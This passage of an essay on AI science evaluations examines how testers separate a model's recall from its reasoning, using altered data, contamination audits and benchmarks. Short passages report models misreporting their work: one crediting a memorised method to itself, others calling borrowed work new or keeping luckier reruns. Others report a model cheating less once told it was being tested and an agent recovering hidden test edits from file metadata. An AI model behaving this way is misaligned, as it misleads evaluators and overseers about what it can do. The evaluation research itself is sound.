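| Tell the judge that matching the official answer is not enough | The figure for reversals rose from 0.12 to 0.83 with Opus as judge, and from 0.10 to 0.73 with GPT | The judge still gave some credit to answers whose evidence had gone |
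| For synthetic problems, compare the answer on reversed data with the agent's own original answer | Gave credit to agents that followed the change but missed the exact value | Works only when the edit transforms the true answer in a known way |

A question about the gene TMPRSS2 gives the clearest case for the extra option. With the gene deleted from the data, Sonnet reported that it was absent, called its answer a low-confidence guess from prior knowledge, and received full marks. Given the same data and the extra option, it declined to answer. For the DNA loop, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the swap. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the official grader failed both answers. It would also have failed an agent that ignored the swap.

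Anyone who grades proposed experiments risks the same mistake. If the answer key lists the cycloheximide chase for questions about protein stability, a judge will mark down a model that correctly switches to chloramphenicol for Cox1.

### Scrambled results

When a model runs experiments in rounds, a tester can alter the results before the model sees them. Most of this work uses CRISPR screens, in which researchers switch genes off or on and look for hits, the genes that change some property of the cell, such as its resistance to a drug. The model picks a batch of genes to test, sees which were hits, and picks the next batch.

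Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested an existing system of this kind, BioDiscoveryAgent, on five published datasets of over 18,000 genes each. The agent chose 128 genes to test in each of five rounds. In the altered condition, the researchers gave each gene the result of another gene chosen at random. The agent therefore saw a realistic set of results that contained no information about which genes mattered.

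| Average number of hits over the five datasets | True results | Scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 30 |

Scrambling the results did not worsen the models' gene choices, so Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models relied on prior knowledge and did not adapt to the results. They also studied molecule selection, but left BioDiscoveryAgent out of that part because it tended to propose molecules that were not in the library.

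The results did contain usable information, at least in places. In one dataset, a standard statistical method that used Llama's internal representations of the genes found 148 hits, while Llama itself found 39. The same method did worse than Llama on three of the other datasets.

All three models are now far behind the best, and two were small even then. Picking genes at random would have found about 30 hits, so Qwen2 did no better than chance. Its result is weak evidence of whether a model with real knowledge of biology would use feedback.

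### Missing results

A year later, *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar test with newer models and 20 CRISPR screens. The models picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In the altered condition, they saw which genes they had already picked but not which were hits. Each score is the ratio of the hits a model found to the hits expected from random choice.

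| Model | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.65 | 2.32 |

All five models did 7% to 12% worse without results. They worked on the same 20 screens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate tests. The drop still shows that current models can use feedback when choosing experiments.

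Most of their success still came from prior knowledge. Gemini found over four times as many hits as random choice without seeing any results. The selection of screens may exaggerate the role of prior knowledge, because Edwards and colleagues kept only those where a leading model could already predict some hits from the description.

The models also seem to have left information unused. The researchers trained a small network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens, rewarding it for hits that it would have missed without the results. In one screen, it used the results for 300 genes to choose its fourth batch, which contained 11 hits. Without those results, the batch would have contained seven. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, they scored 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. Some of that gain comes from AssayFormer's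 knowledge of past screens, but Gemini's curve flattened in the later rounds, when it had the most results.

### What could explain the difference

The two studies altered the results in different ways, but this is unlikely to explain why only one found an effect. Scrambled results are misleading, so a model that relied on feedback should do worse with them than with no results. Even if the older models had recognised the scrambled results as nonsense and ignored them, they should still have done better with true ones.

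Chance is a more serious possibility. If true results had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet as much as they helped the newer models, it would have found about four to eight more hits per dataset. Instead it found one fewer on average, with a margin of error of about four either way, based on the spread across the five datasets. A benefit as large as the newer models received is therefore unlikely for Claude, but five datasets are too few to rule it out firmly.

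The newer models also had more to learn from. They received results nine times before their last choice, compared with four times for the older ones. With a few hits in each batch, a pattern may take several rounds to emerge.

Better models are probably the largest part of the explanation. Edwards and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Wainrib and colleagues, who also scrambled the results and found that sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from true ones. That study altered the results the way older studies had but agreed with the newer findings, which suggests that the difference comes from the models rather than the method.

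Feedback does not help in every task, even with a recent model. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) replayed 36 published assays of protein variants. Claude Opus 5 adjusted the settings of a program that predicts how well each variant works, and chose the rule for picking the next 96 variants to measure. In one condition, Claude revised these choices after each of six rounds. In another, it made them once, and the program kept those settings while learning from the new measurements.

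Revising made no detectable difference to how well the program ranked unseen variants or found the best ones. The intervals are narrow but still include a small benefit. This is not a sign of recall either, because a model that reasons from the results has no reason to change its settings if the same ones suit every round.

### Seasons that contradict the textbook

Deciding what to look for in a dataset is a task that falls between answering a question and choosing an experiment. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes an agent that does this without a research question. The agent proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it on one part of the data. It then runs the same code once on a held-out part, and accepts the hypothesis only if both tests show an effect that is statistically significant and large enough.

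Their ecology data came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post dated photographs of wildlife. Since a model may know the textbook patterns already, the researchers altered five of them in a set of 800 observations. Three were seasonal:

- Birds no longer moved north in spring, because each species stayed near its average latitude all year.
- Fungi peaked in spring instead of autumn, with 77% of their observations now in March to May.
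- Plants peaked in winter instead of spring and summer.

The other two alterations reversed the increase in species towards the equator and gave insects wider ranges than mammals. The photographs stayed the same.

The model kept proposing textbook patterns, such as an autumn peak for fungi, and the statistical tests rejected them. The discoveries that passed matched the altered data. The agent's final list was therefore sound, even though many of the model's ideas had come from memory.

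Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha estimated how many ideas came from memory by counting a hypothesis as based on data if the model had examined the dataset while proposing it. Only a minority of hypotheses met this test, and the share shrank as the run went on. The measure is rough, because a model can open a file without using it. Proposing a textbook pattern is also a reasonable way to start, since most real datasets would confirm it. It becomes a fault when the model keeps proposing such patterns after several have failed. Having the model review its accepted and rejected hypotheses every few rounds increased the number based on data.

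A program can reject a bad hypothesis about fungi in seconds, but a laboratory has no equally fast way to filter out recalled assays. A badly chosen assay may take a week and then give a result that fits every explanation.

### From altered results to proposing an assay

A model that proposes the first assay in a project has no data to work from, so it must rely on prior knowledge and the facts in the prompt. An 83% score without data casts doubt on a benchmark meant to test data analysis, but the prior knowledge behind such a score is useful for a first proposal, as it was for Gemini in the early rounds of the CRISPR screens.

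The competition between knowledge and evidence may carry over to proposals. The statement in a prompt that mitochondrial ribosomes make the protein contradicts what the model would otherwise expect, as the swapped genes do in a data file. But the rate at which agents ignored reversals cannot be applied to proposals, because a sentence in a prompt is easier to notice than a swap among thousands of genes, and a free proposal has no list of options from which to eliminate.

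The CRISPR studies also provide limited evidence about choosing assays, because the assay was fixed and the model chose only genes. The model could succeed by picking genes related to earlier hits, which uses the results but does not require working out what rival explanations predict.

A tester could better tell recall from reasoning by altering the result of a first assay and asking the AI to propose the next assay. Suppose a drug halves the amount of a protein, and the prompt describes a cycloheximide chase in which 45% of the protein remains after eight hours in cells not given the drug.

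| Reported result in drug-treated cells | What it means | A good next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 45% remains | The drug slows synthesis | Measure the messenger RNA, to separate less transcription from less translation |
| 20% remains | The drug speeds degradation | Repeat the chase with the proteasome blocked, to see whether it is what destroys the protein |
| The blot failed | Nothing yet | Repeat the chase |

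Researchers often block the proteasome alongside the chase. A model that proposes doing so after each of the three results is probably following the usual order of experiments, even if each proposal would look sensible on its own. As a null edit, the tester can reorder the measurements, which should not change the next experiment the model proposes.

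## Checking what the model had already seen

Altering a problem helps distinguish recall from reasoning only if the model hasn't already seen the altered version and its answer. Suppose a tester asks how to find out whether a virus makes Cox1 more stable, and accepts a chloramphenicol chase as the right answer. Karniely and colleagues published that experiment in 2016. A model trained on their paper could propose the right inhibitor and explanation without reasoning about where the cell makes Cox1.

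Researchers use "contamination" to mean a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to the answer or to material that gives it away. It differs from the background knowledge that every proposal needs. To reason about Cox1, for example, a model must know that cycloheximide leaves mitochondrial ribosomes working. A tester could put that fact in the prompt without spoiling the problem, but naming the expected experiment would spoil it.

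### What can leak

The table uses the Cox1 problem to show six kinds of leak.

| What leaks | Example | Control | Weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published result | The model knows that Cox1 lasted longer in infected cells | Ask for the result without supplying any data | A correct answer may be a guess |
| The published design | The model knows that the researchers used chloramphenicol | Ask for the design from a bare description, or use unpublished work | A model may have read a paper and still fail to reproduce it on request |
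| The answer key | The model has seen which assays earn marks | Keep the key private | Outsiders can't check the marking |
| Web search | The model finds the paper during the test | Cut off the internet | The model may remember the paper anyway |
| File metadata | A file name shows which results the tester swapped | Write every version of every file with the same program | Traces may remain in places the tester didn't consider |
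| The probe itself | A developer trains a model on the public version of the problem | Write new versions for each test | The new versions may follow a pattern that models can learn |

A published result can reveal part of the design. A model that recalls only that Cox1 lasted longer can propose a stability assay on that basis, even if it doesn't recall how the researchers measured stability. Recalling the result also invalidates any test of the model's ability to predict what each experiment will show, because the model can repeat what the paper found.

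Cutting off the internet changes the task, since scientists normally search the literature when planning an experiment. It also doesn't block other ways of finding the answer, such as searching old logs, where ARIA's agents looked for the hidden rules. A tester who wants to allow searching could record what the model opens and exclude the runs in which it opened the source paper.

### A file name that gave away an edit

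Zhang and Li found a metadata leak while developing their edited data files. They had compressed some of the files with gzip, which can store a file's original name in a header. An agent read the stored name and recovered a swap from it.

The leak can distort the result in either direction. In the question about blood vessel cells, the reversal swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7. An agent that knows about the swap could undo it and answer PECAM1, which would look like recall. It could also guess what the tester wants and answer PAX7, which would look like following the evidence. We would learn little from either answer about how the agent analyses data.

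The files also came with summaries computed from the original data. After the swap, these summaries would still show PECAM1 as the more active gene in blood vessels, so an agent that read them correctly and relied on them would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

Zhang and Li solved both problems by passing every file of every version, including the unedited originals, through one program that writes them all in the same format. Otherwise, a difference in format would have marked out the edited files. A tester who edits papers instead of data needs the same precaution. If only the reversed paper about cycloheximide has a new creation date or a different reference style, the model may detect which paper the tester changed.

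### Asking for the answer from memory

A tester can check whether a model already knows an answer by asking for it before supplying any evidence. Zhang and Li did this, and their Claude agents answered 83% of questions without data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* applies the same method to 118 published formulas in SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark from September 2026 that covers six disciplines. Fourteen models received a description of each problem's input and output variables and made five attempts to write the formula as code. A model counted as recalling a formula if a judge model rated at least three of the five attempts as having the same structure as the best published version.

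Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models, 61 by only some of them, and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%.

The models then worked on each problem in two settings. In one, they received real data and looked for a formula that would fit unseen measurements better than the best published one. In the other, they chose which measurements to make in a simulated world that followed an altered version of a published formula, such as one with an extra term.

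| Average over the models | 11 formulas that all models recalled | 46 formulas that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: beat the published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Real data: about equalled it | 49% | 16% |
| Simulated world: found at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Simulated world: found the whole altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Models beat the published formula three times as often when none of them could recall it. This may be because a model that recalls a good formula submits it without searching for a better one. GPT-5.5 did something like this with the Somigliana formula, which gives the strength of gravity at different latitudes, and scored the same as the published formula. On a problem about industrial chiller efficiency, where no model recalled the formula, GPT-5.5 fitted a new one that closed about 62% of the gap between the published formula and a perfect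 fit.

Another explanation is that famous formulas are harder to improve on, however a model works, because formulas often become famous for being accurate. The audit can't separate these explanations, because models are also likely to recall the more accurate formulas better.

The simulated worlds are more informative because the published formula is only part of the answer there. Models that could recall the formula usually found that part, but recall made no difference to how often they found the whole law. All fourteen models found the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, but none found the altered law. GPT-6 found the whole law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those that no model recalled, so its success doesn't seem to depend on remembering the formula. But the fully recalled group had only 11 formulas, so a moderate effect of recall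 could have gone unnoticed.

The count of 46 could also be off in either direction. If each of the fourteen models had a one-in-ten chance of writing a certain formula correctly on each of its five attempts, the 70 attempts would produce it about seven times on average. But there is an 89% chance that no model would write it correctly at least three times, so it would probably count as recalled by none. A model might also recall a formula from a fuller prompt but not from a bare list of variables. Conversely, a model may work out a formula from physics, so writing it correctly doesn't prove that the model remembered it.

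A tester could run a similar audit on assay problems by removing the facts that make one assay better than another. The stripped prompt might say that a drug lowers Cox1 and ask for an experiment, without listing any rival explanations. If the model names the chloramphenicol chase in most of five fresh sessions, its success on the full prompt is weak evidence that it used the explanations. A problem is more useful if the model rarely names the right assay until the prompt states the rival explanations. For example, few models would propose measuring the RNA inside the mitochondria unless the prompt said that the drug reduces either transcription or translation.

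### Problems from after the cutoff

Testers often avoid contamination by taking problems from papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff, as Zhao and colleagues did with their 24 recent scientific relations. They also compare scores on problems from before and after the cutoff. They usually take a drop as a sign that the model had seen the earlier problems, and equal scores as a sign that it hadn't, but either inference can be wrong.

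Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers that appeared over 26 months. Eight models scored, on average, about 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers. The usual reading is that the earlier papers hadn't leaked into the models' training data.

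The researchers then blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. A judge model scored all three lower on abstracts published after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On an older collection of papers, three other models did worse by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The models did better on papers from before their cutoffs when the questions used the original wording, but not when another model had turned the papers into new questions.

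Zhang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 on papers it had certainly seen. Its training data is public, so they could pick 40 papers from it and estimate which training documents had most influenced each answer. Among a sample of 10,000 documents, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Equal scores before and after a cutoff therefore don't rule out that the model had read every source paper.

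They may still show that reading the papers gave the model little help with questions in that form, which is often what a tester wants to know. Even this conclusion holds only if the earlier and later questions are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later papers may have contained easier material, which could hide a benefit from exposure. The same doubt applies to assay problems, because a tester normally rewrites a paper as a description of some cells and the rival explanations.

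A drop after the cutoff is no easier to interpret. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested how well five leading models forecast events that had already happened. They used only questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. When they split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five models did significantly better, relative to crowd forecasts, on the earlier half. A tester using the standard check would have concluded that all four were contaminated.

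A model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff, and its knowledge goes out of date. A gap in scores can come from this, from leaked answers, or from both. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of questions can separate the two causes without information from outside the test.

An older model whose training cutoff comes before all the problems can show how much of a drop in scores has causes other than contamination. In an invented example, a model proposes a good experiment for 70% of problems from before its cutoff and 60% of later ones. An older model from the same developer scores 55% and 50% on the same two sets. Its 5-point drop can't be contamination, because none of the source papers could have been in its training data, so contamination would account for about 5 of the newer model's 10 points. This works only if gaps in legitimate knowledge lower both models' scores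 on the later problems by the same amount. If the older model were too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its score wouldn't drop, and the tester would wrongly attribute all 10 points to contamination.

Another approach is to check whether scores drop suddenly exactly at the cutoff, since scores based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually. Zhang and Stadie applied such methods to current models and found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five that had failed the simpler comparison.

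They also show that partial exposure can matter almost as much as complete exposure. Suppose a model that had not seen the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error of its forecast is 0.6², or 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in its training data moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.3², or 0.09. The calculation applies to forecasts and not directly to proposed experiments, but it is a reason to worry about conference abstracts and preprints that report only part of a study.

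Even a perfectly enforced cutoff doesn't solve the main difficulty with assays, which is that a new paper may answer a new question with a decades-old method. For example, the 2026 study of a gold-based compound that marks proteins for destruction used an eight-hour cycloheximide treatment. If a model trained years earlier proposed the same experiment, it couldn't have recalled the study, but it could still have recalled the assay.

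Testers can learn more from new papers by choosing those in which the usual assay would have failed and the researchers used something else. They should also check for earlier preprints and talks, because the work may have been public long before the journal article's date.

### Problems that models can prepare for

A clean test can become contaminated through use. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks from open-source projects, was for a time the usual measure of how well models write software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination as one reason for abandoning it. For some tasks, every leading model the company tested could reproduce word for word either the original programmer's fix or details of the problem text.

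The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a test accepts only one of several correct fixes, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over a model that works out a different one. An answer key that accepts only the assay in the published paper would give the same advantage to a model that remembers the paper.

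OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved greatly at coding during that time, but developers could also prepare for the tasks because they were public, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed to the rise.

A developer could prepare a model for these problems without training it on the exact ones. Once the cycloheximide problem is public, the developer could generate thousands of others in which the usual inhibitor fails. A model trained on them might learn to work out what each rival hypothesis predicts. It might also learn that a strange fact in a prompt means the standard assay is wrong, and it would then pass every reversal. Null edits, such as the version in which cycloheximide merely turns the cells blue, would expose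 this habit.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when peralice (2026) told it that a task belonged to a benchmark.

Keeping the problems secret prevents most preparation, and ARIA does so for the rules of its virtual worlds. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests experimental design on eight AI research problems that have likewise not been released. Each model designs experiments and draws conclusions, and the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Sherburn compares how much computing each model needs to reach the score of the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching that score with less than half the expert's computing (the expert used 2.3 times as much, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

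Since the problems are new and private, remembered answers are unlikely to explain this result. The model may still have relied on standard techniques from published research, which the experts could also use. Keeping the problems private also prevents other researchers from examining them or altering them to see whether the designs change.

Testers can also use unpublished research. In a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a finished but unreleased paper. The agent can't have read the paper, and the paper's authors already know how hard the question is. Each paper is usable only until its release, so testers constantly need new ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a plan to repeat such evaluations regularly.

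### A training method that some models had seen

The research group Epoch AI compared models that had already seen a task's answer with models that hadn't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a task in which an agent must invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The task compares the agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from feedback on its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

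GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while the study was under way. Their training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details.

| Model | Exposure to SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in training | The highest score, with a method based on part of SDPO |
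| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in training | Tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5 | Received the paper's text | Still below the original SDPO score |

Without the other evidence, Astra's lead could have been mistaken for a gain in inventiveness. Astra did not mention SDPO in its write-up or say that the method came from earlier work. The record of its actions was better evidence than the write-up, because it shows that Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO", a term that nothing in the task would have suggested. Owen and Bye conclude that memory accounts for most of Astra's score.

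Astra is also a newer model than Sol, so the difference between their scores reflects ability as well as exposure. Giving Fable 5 the paper tests exposure more cleanly because the model stays the same. Fable 5 still failed to match the original, as did Astra and Fable 5.1, which suggests that knowing a design is not enough to carry it out. Exposure could help far more with a written proposal, where a model only has to name the method.

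Sol's result shows that a model that hasn't seen the answer can still rely on recall. Owen and Bye attribute its small gain to earlier methods it had access to, although Sol presented the work as new. Sol and Fable 5 also reran nearly identical training and kept the luckier results, which inflated the gains they reported. These findings all concern one invention, so they can't show how often models would succeed with others.

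### Proposals judged against a scholar's published work

SnyderBench, a test from political science, is closer to a free proposal because the models choose both the question and the design. Hall and Myers (2026) describe it in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* and named it after the political economist James Snyder, who once advised Hall. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Fifteen attempts per model produced over 260 usable proposals. The prompt included summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good work.

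Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about an important question if nobody yet knew the answers.

GPT-4's designs won only 9% of their comparisons, and models did little better for nearly two years. From January 2026, almost every leading model from OpenAI and Anthropic produced designs that the graders preferred to Snyder's. The graders still found the models' research questions much less valuable, but this finding is less secure because the human graders didn't agree consistently on the value of questions.

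The summaries in the prompt can't easily explain the change in 2026, because the older models received them too. But stronger models may have made better use of them.

A more serious alternative is that the models learned the better designs in training. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since developed and taught better methods. Hall and Myers observe that early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which confuses the policy's effects with other differences between the states. The 2026 models look for natural experiments, in which some rule or accident divides people into groups almost at random. They may have reasoned that this would rule out other causes, or they may have just replaced an old stock design with a newer and better one, much as a model might learn to produce "chloramphenicol" whenever "mitochondria"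 appears in a prompt.

The grading wouldn't reveal a copied design. Hall and Myers chose graders who knew little of Snyder's work, which helped keep the comparison blind but made them less likely to recognise a design from his papers. The instruction to treat the answers as unknown also meant a proposal lost nothing by repeating an existing study. A proposal also only has to describe its design, whereas a published study had to work with the data that existed.

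Searching for the published study closest to each winning proposal would show how many of the designs were new. Hall and Myers would also like to test the models against ideas that Snyder hasn't published, so that the models couldn't be recalling the papers used for comparison. The models could still be recalling a general design, so a tester would need to change the political setting as well.

Suppose a model is asked to test whether higher pay attracts better mayors. An invented state law raises mayors' pay in towns with more than 5,000 people, and the model proposes comparing towns just above that line with towns just below it. The tester then adds that towns above 5,000 also switch to a different voting system, so the comparison can no longer separate the effect of pay from the effect of the voting system. A model that reasoned its way to the design should look for another, such as comparing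 towns before and after a year when the state changed only the pay. If the model keeps the original comparison even though it can explain in a separate session what the voting system does, it is probably recalling a standard design.
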